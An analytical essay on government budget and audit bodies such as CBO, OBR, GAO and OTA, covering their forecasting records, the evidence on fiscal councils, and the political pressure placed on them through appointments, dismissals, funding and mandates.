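In September 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (2025) published its new forecast alongside those of Blue Chip, the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. CBO expected growth of 1.4 percent that year, while the Federal Reserve expected 1.6 percent and the Office of Management and Budget 1.8 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*.

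The gap was wider for later years. OMB projected growth of about 3 percent a year, while CBO expected 2.2 percent in 2026 and about 1.8 percent after that, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, also found the administration's forecasts out of line with those of both CBO and private forecasters.

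A White House spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2025), replied that forecasters had been just as pessimistic in Trump's first term and that the president would prove them wrong again. CBO's 2018 forecast did turn out too low. It projected average growth of 2.0 percent a year through 2024, and growth averaged 2.5 percent despite the pandemic. Agreement with other forecasters protects CBO from accusations of bias, but forecasters often all miss the same recession or change in productivity.

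### Do fiscal councils improve budgets?

Enough countries now have fiscal councils for researchers to test whether they make a difference. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) used International Monetary Fund (IMF) data on 39 of them. It compared each country's forecasts and compliance with budget rules over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a cautious political culture. Having a council was associated with more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts, and with better compliance, though the researchers called this evidence "tentative".

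The main difficulty in measuring the councils' effect is reverse causation. A government that has decided to take its budget seriously may create a council and improve its forecasts at the same time, and the council may then get credit for improvement that the government's decision caused. Two-thirds of the 39 councils date from after 2007, and many governments set them up just after a financial crisis had discredited their budgets, so some improvement was likely even without a council.

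European Union law required many members to set up an independent council, which ought to help researchers, because those governments did not choose to have one. But Beetsma and colleagues point out that a council a country never wanted may have little political support. Its results may therefore be weak evidence about councils that countries created willingly.

However, *Fiscal forecast errors* (Pérez, 2012) compared governments' budget forecasts with those of international organisations for 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007, and found that the organisations' forecasts were no better and were also politically distorted. These organisations were not national fiscal councils, but the finding suggests that forecasters outside government may still be biased.

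Forecast bias matters because governments spend money they wrongly expect to have. SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, an analysis of EU countries from 1998 to 2019, found that overestimating growth led to worse budget results. Better forecasts would therefore plausibly reduce deficits, but the analysis does not show that councils have reduced them. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) examined 54 councils and found that countries with stronger rules and councils had less biased forecasts. Countries still complied with their budget rules only about 60 percent of the time, and the paper concluded that having rules and a council is not enough.

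In Britain, the OBR took over forecasting from the Treasury, so their records can be compared. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that, leaving aside the pandemic, its forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier ones. Lydia Prieg, a critic of the OBR at the left-leaning New Economics Foundation, largely agreed. She told the Treasury Committee that the OBR forecasts better than the Treasury did one to three years ahead, but struggles at four or five. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, added that the OBR's medium-term forecasts have been too optimistic, partly because it must accept the government's spending plans.

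The largest claimed benefit of fiscal councils is that they lower government borrowing costs. The Resolution Foundation told the Treasury Committee that studies imply a saving for Britain of £37 billion to £55 billion a year. It applied an estimate that effective budget rules monitored by a council reduce borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points to the government's gross debt, which works out at about £3.1 trillion.

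I do not put much weight on this figure. It measures the combined effect of good rules and a council, averaged across countries, and lenders may simply charge less to governments that were already careful. The calculation also applies the lower rate to all the debt at once. That is reasonable for an office that has existed for 15 years, but it would exaggerate the first-year cost of closing the office, because a government pays a new interest rate only as it borrows or refinances.

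One of the three studies the foundation cites, by Acalin and colleagues, has a smaller headline effect. It found that rules with strong correction mechanisms, which commit a government in advance to specific steps if it breaks a limit, reduce borrowing costs by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points. *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads* (2025), a related IMF paper, links the upper figure to just six countries, including Armenia, Costa Rica and Poland. Reductions in that range would save £9 billion to £23 billion a year on British debt, but the saving would come from well-designed rules rather than from a council.

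### The critics

CBO's critics have found some large misses in its estimates for major laws. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for transparency in government spending, accepts that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable but calls its estimate for the Affordable Care Act a trillion-dollar miss. In 2010 CBO put the net cost of the law's insurance provisions at $788 billion for 2010 to 2019, and its 2012 estimate was $1.76 trillion for 2012 to 2022.

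This comparison is misleading, because the main provisions started in 2014 and the later period includes three more years of them. OpenTheBooks acknowledges the difference in timing but keeps the headline. Its other figures suggest that CBO instead overestimated the cost. From 2014 to 2024 the law's insurance subsidies and Medicaid expansion cost somewhat under $1.6 trillion, less than the roughly $1.8 trillion that CBO projected in 2014.

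Other examples are harder to dismiss. CBO expected the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and health law, to reduce deficits by $238 billion over ten years, but OpenTheBooks reports that by 2024 the projection had changed to a $300 billion increase. The official estimate of the cost of the 2017 tax cuts rose from $1.438 trillion to $1.889 trillion within about four months of the law's passage. The new estimate exceeded the $1.5 trillion cap under which Republicans had passed the law through reconciliation, but it came too late to affect the vote.

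Joyce replies that there is little evidence that CBO systematically underestimates costs. For example, it initially overestimated the cost of the 2003 Medicare drug benefit by about $200 billion out of $550 billion. Nor have its errors consistently favoured one party. However, evidence of bias in individual estimates is lacking partly because CBO does not systematically compare them with what happened. It does not do so because most bills never pass, and most of those that do modify existing programmes. Its annual audit covers only the budget as a whole.

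Another complaint is that outsiders cannot inspect the models. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, an essay on the 2025 tax law, calls on CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation to release all of them. When CBO scored that law's wider economic effects, it relied on an estimate of how much government debt raises interest rates. CBO was reconsidering that estimate within a month of the law's passage, and readers of the score had no warning of this.

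Rivlin told Congress in 2018 that critics seemed to imagine a vast storehouse of models ready to run. For a new kind of proposal there may be no model to release, and writing up analysts' reasoning so that others can reproduce it takes time from the next estimate. She concluded that "more transparency requires more staff". Joyce suspects that some critics' real objection is to the results. Both replies seem fair to me, but neither justifies withholding the models that do exist.

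A single figure also looks more certain than it is. In 2001 CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over ten years. The projection helped make the case for President George W. Bush's tax cuts, but the surpluses never arrived. CBO had described the figure as the middle of a range. Joyce still defends single figures, because bills must be checked against dollar limits and because supporters of a bill would quote the low end of a range and opponents the high end.

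*Hubris in Scorekeeping* answers that politicians already choose among the numbers of think tanks and the White House. It says CBO could keep its single figure while rating its confidence in each major part of a score as low, medium or high, as American intelligence agencies do with their assessments. This seems like an easy improvement. CBO already does something similar for its economic forecasts. In 2023 it projected growth of 1.9 percent a year over five years and, based on its past errors, gave a two-thirds chance that the true figure would be between 0.6 and 3.1 percent.

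False precision does more harm in Britain. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, told the Treasury Committee that if government spending and revenue are each about £1.5 trillion, a 1 percent error in both can add £30 billion to the deficit. Yet chancellors rewrite budgets over much smaller sums. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, says the government fine-tunes taxes and spending to match changes in the forecast, which leads to rushed and worse policy. The OBR publishes charts showing how uncertain its forecasts are, but the fiscal rules depend on the central forecast.

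The most fundamental criticism is that technical rules hide political choices. The New Economics Foundation's *A democratic fiscal framework* (2025) argues that Britain's system gives the OBR an "effective veto" over the policies of an elected chancellor. Prieg told the Treasury Committee that economists disagree about almost every number in the OBR's model, so each choice is a value judgment, including its habit of picking one from the middle of the published range. Stephanie Kelton, a former adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, has a similar complaint about CBO. When she asked its economists about a $1 trillion infrastructure plan, they assumed that government borrowing would displace private investment, whereas she believes borrowing can encourage it.

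The foundation mainly blames the fiscal rules and says that in any other context the OBR would be a well-designed institution. It wants the Treasury to resume making the official forecast. A new Office for Fiscal Transparency would publish its disagreements with that forecast, and a committee of economists would say which side it found more convincing. A chancellor with some expert support could then go ahead.

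Curtice rejected the word "veto", saying that a chancellor who disagrees with the OBR can go ahead anyway. She added that the OBR has been too optimistic, so on average it has let governments borrow more than they should have. John Glen, a former Treasury minister on the committee, answered that in practice no chancellor would dare defy the OBR after what happened to Kwasi Kwarteng's budget in 2022. Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the OBR, thinks some plans never leave the Treasury because officials expect the OBR to react badly.

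I find the foundation's diagnosis more convincing than its remedy. Value judgments do shape the forecasts, and publishing dissent would make those judgments easier to see. But the remedy would return the forecast to the Treasury, which has an obvious reason to be optimistic. Clift also warned that nearly all councils that don't produce an official forecast have less power and less access to government information. An office that only reviews forecasts might therefore be easier to ignore.

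### Being believed and being used

CBO would keep much of its influence even if nobody trusted it. Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, gave a practical reason at an event covered in Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015). He said that without CBO, Congress might manage to name a few post offices, but it would still need cost estimates. Kelton is more critical, describing the process as a game in which politicians lean on CBO to get a "permission slip" for their bills.

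President Obama had promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit, so CBO's score determined whether he could sign the Affordable Care Act without breaking that promise. The bill's drafters shaped many provisions around how CBO would count them. They would have had to do much the same whether they thought CBO's analysis was excellent or mediocre.

Voluntary use of CBO's figures is better evidence that people believe them than use that is required. Goldman Sachs sent an economist to CBO's fortieth anniversary event as a regular user of its work, and journalists and think tanks across the political spectrum rely on its projections. All of them could use other sources if they thought CBO was biased.

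CBO's influence also depends heavily on whether a rule backs its work. Joyce finds that its legally required cost estimates of individual bills consistently influence what Congress passes. Its projections of the overall budget have mattered mainly when Congress already wanted to reduce deficits, as in the 1990s. CBO has warned about rising debt for most of its history, and few in Congress dispute the numbers, but federal debt still rose from 31 percent of GDP in 2001 to 100 percent in 2020.

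## What happens when such a body displeases those in power?

Politicians who dislike an advisory body's findings can dismiss its head, choose a friendlier successor, cut its funding or rewrite its mandate. A law can make these actions harder. Politicians can also try to persuade the public not to believe the body, and a law can do little about that.

The OECD's 22 principles for independent fiscal institutions describe what a law governing such a body should contain. Governments should choose the head on merit, without regard to party. Legislation should define the mandate, the length of the head's term, and the grounds and procedure for dismissal. The term should preferably not follow the electoral calendar. Funding should match the body's duties, ideally with multiyear commitments, and outside experts should evaluate its work. The principles are not binding, and the OECD wrote them for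 fiscal councils, but auditors and statistical agencies face the same kinds of pressure.

The rules for four bodies differ considerably. The fourth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), compiles the US employment figures.

| Body | Who chooses the head | Term | Who can remove the head | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends names | 15 years, once only | Congress, by impeachment or for listed causes | Congress |
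| CBO | The leaders of the House and Senate | 4 years, renewable | Either chamber, by resolution | Congress |
| OBR | The chancellor, with the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee | 5 years, renewable once | The chancellor, with the same committee's consent | The Treasury |
| BLS | The president, with the Senate's consent | 4 years | The president | Congress |

### Choosing the head

On paper, GAO's comptroller general is the best protected of the four. Govinfo's *Title 31* rules out a second term, so the comptroller general has no reason to please whoever might grant one. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general. But these protections begin only after appointment, and they protect a partisan appointee as well as an impartial one. The 15-year term also makes each appointment unusually valuable.

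The president nominates the comptroller general even though GAO works for Congress. Congress created a selection commission in 1980 to give itself more say in the choice. Its ten members are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one oversight committee in each. The commission must recommend at least three people. A party that controls both chambers has six of the ten seats, so the minority can take part but can't block a recommendation.

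Only three presidents had used this procedure before 2026, and all three waited for the recommendations and chose from them, according to the National Taxpayers Union and Project on Government Oversight's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*. When the two parties sent Bill Clinton separate lists, he picked David Walker from the Republican one. Under Barack Obama, the Democrats sent a list that Republicans had not agreed to. Obama passed over the person Republicans most objected to and chose Gene Dodaro, a career GAO official, whom the Senate confirmed without opposition in 2010.

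Dodaro's term ended on December 29, 2025, without a successor. An earlier vacancy lasted two years, until Walker filled the post in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO* (2005). By law, the comptroller general designates an acting head from GAO's own staff for when the deputy's post is also vacant. Orice Williams Brown, the chief operating officer, therefore took over the next day, and the president had no opportunity to install someone of his own.

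This protection seems to have worked. In September 2026, under Brown, GAO found that the Trump administration had illegally cancelled $810 million through a "pocket rescission", holding the money back until the legal authority to spend it expired. In November it reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the property value for a warehouse near Detroit that turned out to be unsuitable as a detention centre.

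The selection commission did not work. Rand Paul, a Republican who sits on it as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, said in December 2025 that picking someone "real active in political processes" would be a mistake (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). Republicans had reason to hurry because, as of January 2026, the Senate would sit for only 22 more weeks before the November election, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026).

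The commission never met. Republicans then lost the election and control of the next Congress. The commission's four Democrats complained in a statement that, after two years of ignoring requests to begin, Republicans were now giving them less than 24 hours to submit names (Talking Points Memo, *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*).

On November 16 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to head the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Ueland was Trump's director of legislative affairs in his first term and, before that, a senior aide to Republican Senate leaders. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented for a president to nominate a top OMB official for the job.

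The conflict of interest is clear. GAO has found 12 cases in which OMB violated the 1974 law against withholding money that Congress has appropriated, and has about two dozen other inquiries open into the administration's spending. That law also lets the comptroller general sue to get the money released. Republican Senator Susan Collins of Maine said that only GAO has this power. GAO has not sued the Trump administration, and a new comptroller general could leave it that way for years by taking no action.

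Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, also accused OMB of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits while Ueland helped run OMB. More than 20 former inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, wrote to oppose the nomination. Some Republicans objected mainly to the procedure. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* reports that Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska said she had no problem with Ueland personally but had a "real problem" with senators ignoring their own law.

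At his hearing on November 19 Ueland replied that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He said he had told his boss, Russell Vought, that he wanted the job, but that they had not discussed it further. He argued that experience at OMB would be useful at GAO, and gave GAO a "medium" grade because 30 items remained on its list of high-risk government programmes, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. Ueland said he disagreed with Vought's statement that GAO shouldn't exist.

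Ueland was less forthcoming about the findings against his own office. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026), he said he had deliberately not read GAO's reports, to avoid prejudging them. In written answers he described himself as "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts clarify them. Nominees often decline to prejudge cases, but that excuse is weaker for a senior manager at the office the reports were about, who might have been expected to read them as part of his existing job.

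The nomination's legality was disputed. Dodaro and Walker, the two previous comptrollers general, argued in a joint op-ed that the law requires the commission's list. James Lankford, a Republican on the committee, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the spirit.

Lankford's reading of the president's role looks closer to the text. The commission "shall recommend at least 3 individuals", but no clause requires the president to wait for the list or to choose from it. Notes printed with the statute show that the 1980 version had the commission submit names to the president "for consideration", which suggests that Congress meant the list as advice. But the commission plainly did not do what the law required. The law sets no deadline and no penalty, so the process depended on congressional leaders wanting to hold the meetings.

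The committee approved Ueland on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Republican leaders were preparing to confirm more than 100 nominees in a single vote by the end of the month. But Senate rules let any one senator keep a nominee out of such a group, as Jewish Insider's *Sen. Thom Tillis blocks advancement of Sarah Rogers to lead USAGM* (2026) explains about another nomination. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, used that power against Ueland. He said he could not imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from the people who had put him in the job.

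John Curtis of Utah, another Republican doubter, was persuaded after Ueland promised to uphold GAO's independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026). Curtis said he would use his oversight powers to make sure Ueland kept his word. It is unclear how much those powers could achieve, because a comptroller general is hard to remove.

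As of early December the full Senate had not voted. Republican leaders can still give Ueland a vote of his own, but time is short. Republicans began this Congress with 53 senators. With that number, if Tillis, Murkowski and Collins joined every Democrat in voting no, the result would be a 50–50 tie, which the vice president could break. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) points out that Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won a Republican seat in Ohio, takes office in mid-December. After that, the same three defections would defeat the nomination.

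If the Senate does nothing, the nomination lapses in January. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised a "bipartisan process" under the new majority, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*. A general Senate rule about group votes and one senator who does not face re-election have delayed Ueland so far, and neither is related to the protections Congress wrote for GAO.

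The position of CBO's director also depends a good deal on custom. By informal arrangement, the chairs of the House and Senate Budget Committees take turns leading the search for a director, according to The Baltimore Sun's *'He’s respected on both sides of the aisle'*. A Republican chairman led the search that selected Phillip Swagel in 2019, and the Democratic chairman of the House committee endorsed the choice. In 2023 a Democrat and a Republican jointly reappointed him.

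Swagel's term ends on January 3, 2027, just as the new Congress begins. The OECD advises against this kind of timing, because a new majority can replace the director as one of its first acts. Swagel's predecessor stayed on for about five months after his term expired while the committees looked for a successor, so a change need not be immediate.

### Dismissing the head

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are routine because some employers answer the monthly survey late, but these were unusually large. Within hours, Trump said the figures were rigged, without offering evidence, and ordered the dismissal of the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer.

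The commissioner has a fixed four-year term, but the law lets the president end it early without giving a reason. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 the year before her dismissal, but that support did not protect her. The OECD's standard calls for a list of permitted grounds for dismissal, which the law lacks.

The effect on the statistics was probably small at first, because career staff compile the jobs figures and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly ready for publication. McEntarfer's deputy took over. Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September after it met opposition. The greater danger is that the next commissioner and the people who use the data will know what happened to McEntarfer.

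Trump could not do the same to Dodaro, although GAO was causing him more trouble. By November 2025 he had fired or demoted at least 20 inspectors general and dismissed the heads of two federal ethics and whistleblower agencies, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). Dodaro served out his full term. When the White House tried to place a team from its cost-cutting initiative, the Department of Government Efficiency, inside GAO, the agency refused, saying that it belongs to the legislative branch and is not subject to executive orders.

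Congress can remove a comptroller general by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A joint resolution must also be based on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or other conduct involving moral turpitude. Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has noted that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they then held the presidency and both chambers. "Inefficiency" is vague enough to make this plausible. Such a removal would also show later majorities how to remove a comptroller general they disliked.

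CBO's director is far more exposed, because either chamber can remove the director by a simple resolution, without the consent of the other chamber or the president. On January 15, 2026, a member of the House introduced *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a resolution that would have dismissed Swagel as soon as the House adopted it. A bill proposed the same day would have renamed the agency the "China Budget Office". The House sent the removal resolution to its Budget Committee, and The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) lists no further action. Angry majorities have had the power to remove a CBO director for half a century, but by fairly strong custom no chamber has ever done so.

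The head of such a body can also leave without being dismissed. On November 26, 2025, the OBR's forecast became available online almost an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented her budget. It described her main tax measures, and journalists and traders found it by guessing its web address. In its own investigation, the OBR called the early release the worst failure in its 15-year history, blamed weaknesses in how it published documents, and found that someone had also opened the March 2025 forecast early. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chairman, resigned on December 1.

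The chancellor could not have dismissed Hughes without the consent of the Treasury Committee, but that protection does not apply when someone resigns. Three days before he resigned, the OBR had embarrassed the Treasury by publishing its letter correcting press reports about the forecast, so some people suspected that the leak was a pretext for his departure. But releasing a market-sensitive document early was itself a serious failure, and the head of a commercial forecaster might well have resigned over it too.

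The Treasury Committee then held an inquiry into the OBR as a whole and took evidence from critics and defenders of its forecasts. The committee must also approve Hughes's successor, so the government cannot use the vacancy to install a chairman whom Parliament rejects. The legal protection therefore remained in place after the chairman it was meant to protect had gone. The OBR's weak point was its website, which was unrelated to the quality of its economics.

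### Cutting the money and changing the mandate

Hungary shows how quickly a government can get rid of a fiscal council when nothing else prevents it. Parliament created the council in 2008, during a financial crisis, with a professional staff and three members serving nine-year, non-renewable terms. Its chairman, George Kopits, was a former International Monetary Fund economist. A different officeholder nominated each member, which made it hard for any one party to capture the council. Most of these arrangements would have met the OECD's standards.

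In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. That autumn the council criticised the new government's budget and tax plans. In response, the government removed nearly all of the council's funding from the 2011 budget. Parliament then changed the law, closing the council's staff office and ending the members' terms early.

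Hungary still has a body called the Fiscal Council. After the change, its members were the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chairman appointed by the country's president. The head of the audit office had been a Fidesz member of parliament until 2010. The new constitution gave the council a veto over the budget, a power that neither CBO nor the OBR has. But the council no longer had a substantial staff of its own to work out whether a budget deserved a veto.

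Nine-year terms did not protect the members of Hungary's council, because the people they had annoyed could rewrite the law that guaranteed those terms. American advisory bodies are safer mainly because changing a statute normally takes both chambers, the president's signature and 60 votes in the Senate. Those obstacles protect every law, and a party with large enough majorities could overcome them.

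Cutting funds is easier than changing a statute, because Congress must pass new spending bills every year. Congress closed its technology office this way in 1995. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's funding roughly in half, but the final bill kept it about level. GAO survived because enough members of both chambers wanted to keep it, not because any rule required it. None of the three Washington bodies has the multi-year funding that the OECD recommends. The OBR does, but its funding comes from the Treasury, whose plans it judges.

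CBO's more immediate issue is its mandate. At a House Budget Committee oversight hearing on November 18, 2025, Republicans pressed Swagel about accuracy, transparency and outdated projections. The hearing was not wholly hostile. The committee's *Top Moments* (2025) shows the chairman, Jodey Arrington, getting Swagel to confirm CBO's finding that the Republicans' 2025 budget law would lower health insurance premiums.

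Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that CBO rarely updates its baseline late in the year, when Congress often passes large packages. Swagel agreed that more updates would be useful, but said CBO had published none since January 17 because work on the budget law had left no time for them.

Several bills followed. Congress Docket's *CBO Oversight Act* (2025) summarises one, introduced on the day of the hearing, that would require the director to testify to both Budget Committees every year. Moore reintroduced a bill whose 2024 version called for at least two baseline updates a year. Ron Estes of Kansas introduced another on how the baseline treats executive actions and court rulings. Much of this was not new, as the committee had approved six CBO bills in September 2024 and the House had passed Moore's unanimously.

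In *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*, written testimony for the hearing, Brady of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation describes more than two dozen proposals to reform CBO. Most would make CBO publish more, such as comparisons of its original estimates with what laws actually cost. These would add to its workload without giving politicians more control over its conclusions.

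The proposed HEALTH Panel Act deserves more caution. It would create a 15-member panel to review CBO's health analysis every year, and CBO would have to explain how it had used the panel's recommendations. The two parties' leaders on the Budget Committees would choose 12 of the members, and CBO's director would choose only three. Because the appointments would be balanced between the parties, the panel would be bipartisan rather than nonpartisan, and members might feel obliged to defend the views of whoever appointed them.

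Congress can also alter CBO's results by changing its instructions. Several assumptions that Congress requires in the baseline, such as full Social Security benefits, added $3.1 trillion, before interest, to the deficits CBO projected for 2026 to 2035, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). There may be good reasons for each assumption, but a majority that disliked CBO's deficit figures could change them substantially by amending the rules, without criticising CBO's analysts. The OECD's advice to put the mandate in legislation offers little protection here, because the legislature itself would be applying the pressure.

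### Public attack

A statute cannot stop politicians from calling an advisory body biased. After GAO's finding on the $810 million, Vought wrote on X that the agency had become "hyper partisan" and that it based its legal judgments on which party held the White House. A year earlier, he had told federal agencies to regard its reports and legal opinions as "non-binding". The administration argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive. Agencies that accept this argument can ignore a finding without showing that it is wrong.

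An independent review is one of the few practical ways to answer charges of bias, and the OECD recommends regular ones. At the 2025 hearing Arrington said that CBO had gone 50 years with no audit except of its finances, and asked Swagel to support one. Swagel agreed, adding that the details would matter and that it would take the right group to assess the work CBO does specifically for legislation. Some House members had earlier suggested an audit limited to CBO's technology, models and organisation. That would be safer than asking reviewers chosen by a majority party to decide whether individual estimates were fair.

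GAO seems to have lost little support in Congress over Vought's attacks. Even while defending Ueland's nomination, Paul acknowledged "bipartisan agreement that the GAO does a good job and is objective", according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The appointment could do more damage. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party comes to see the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Republicans would have given Democrats a reason to distrust GAO's work, even if the career staff went on doing it as before.

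## Why did Congress close its technology office and keep its budget office?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 for much the same reason. Members were tired of relying on the executive branch for information. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House during the debate on OTA that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding OTA but kept CBO.

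### How Congress designed the office

The idea for OTA grew out of concern about pollution and other side effects of technology. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, wanted Congress to foresee such effects and manage them. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reports that critics, especially in industry, feared regulation in disguise and talked of "technology harassment", while members of Congress worried that a new office would take power from their committees. Supporters therefore said less about early warning and promised an office that would supply information when committees asked for it.

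The act kept OTA under close congressional control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, twelve legislators sat on its governing board, three from each party in each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a full assessment. In practice, OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office.

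Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for. The act put no such general duty on companies, but a majority of the board could issue a subpoena, though the board apparently never did. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, explained in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that many board members also chaired committees with their own subpoena powers, so when an agency was reluctant to cooperate, OTA asked one of them for help and usually got what it needed. The act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts had to work from other people's data.

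OTA described several options and their likely consequences in its reports, and left the choice to Congress. Blair says that OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, realised this was a mistake and never made any again.

OTA's balanced board did not keep politics out at first. Some board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff, and in 1977 a Republican member resigned, complaining that the chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, was running a "one-man operation". Russell Peterson, who became director soon afterwards, ended the patronage. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, Peterson recalls replying that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. The office's reputation recovered, and by 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings found that members of both parties considered OTA "highly credible", as Cato Unbound's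 *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts.

### A study of missile defence, from request to publication

A full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the process. After the board approved a request, OTA typically assigned a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. Outside contractors did much of the research. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 experts and representatives of interested groups usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. The director and then the board had to approve the final version.

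OTA's best-known dispute began with a paper produced without most of these steps. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, popularly known as "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, to write a background paper. Background papers needed neither an advisory panel nor the board's approval. This one cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board.

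Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, examined lasers and other weapons meant to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. The engines of the American MX missile burned for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in under a minute, at an altitude of only 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried a quarter less payload. The Soviet Union could therefore build missiles that left the defence without most of its time to act, and some beam weapons could not reach that far into the atmosphere. Carter thought the prospect of a successful defence was too remote to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy".

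Two senators, one from each party, had asked for the paper while Carter was still writing it. One of them released it on April 24, 1984, the day after board members received their copies and the day before a hearing on the subject. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it, citing numerous errors, and critics accused Carter of revealing classified material. John Gibbons, OTA's director, sent the paper and the Pentagon's objections to three outside experts, who advised him not to withdraw it. Warner complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. He still thought OTA's quality control was generally as careful as CBO's. His first recommendation was that OTA should publish nothing without the board's approval.

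Meanwhile, the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees had requested a full assessment, which the board ordered on March 22, 1984. At that day's meeting, Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice-chairman, worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

This time OTA followed its usual process. The 21-member advisory panel included Carter, but also Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter criticising Carter's paper, and executives from several defence companies. Warner still counted about four opponents of missile defence for every sympathiser. In August the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) wrote to the Central Intelligence Agency asking for its analysts' help, and in December it held a workshop on Soviet military doctrine.

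The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* in September 1985, 18 months after the board ordered it. Its stated aim was to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. OTA concluded that no defence could guarantee the survival of the American population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it, but that a defence could protect a substantial fraction of America's land-based missiles if the military also changed how it based them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*, Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, used the report to question the wisdom of the $26 billion research programme. A Pentagon spokesman disagreed with Aspin but said he had not seen the report.

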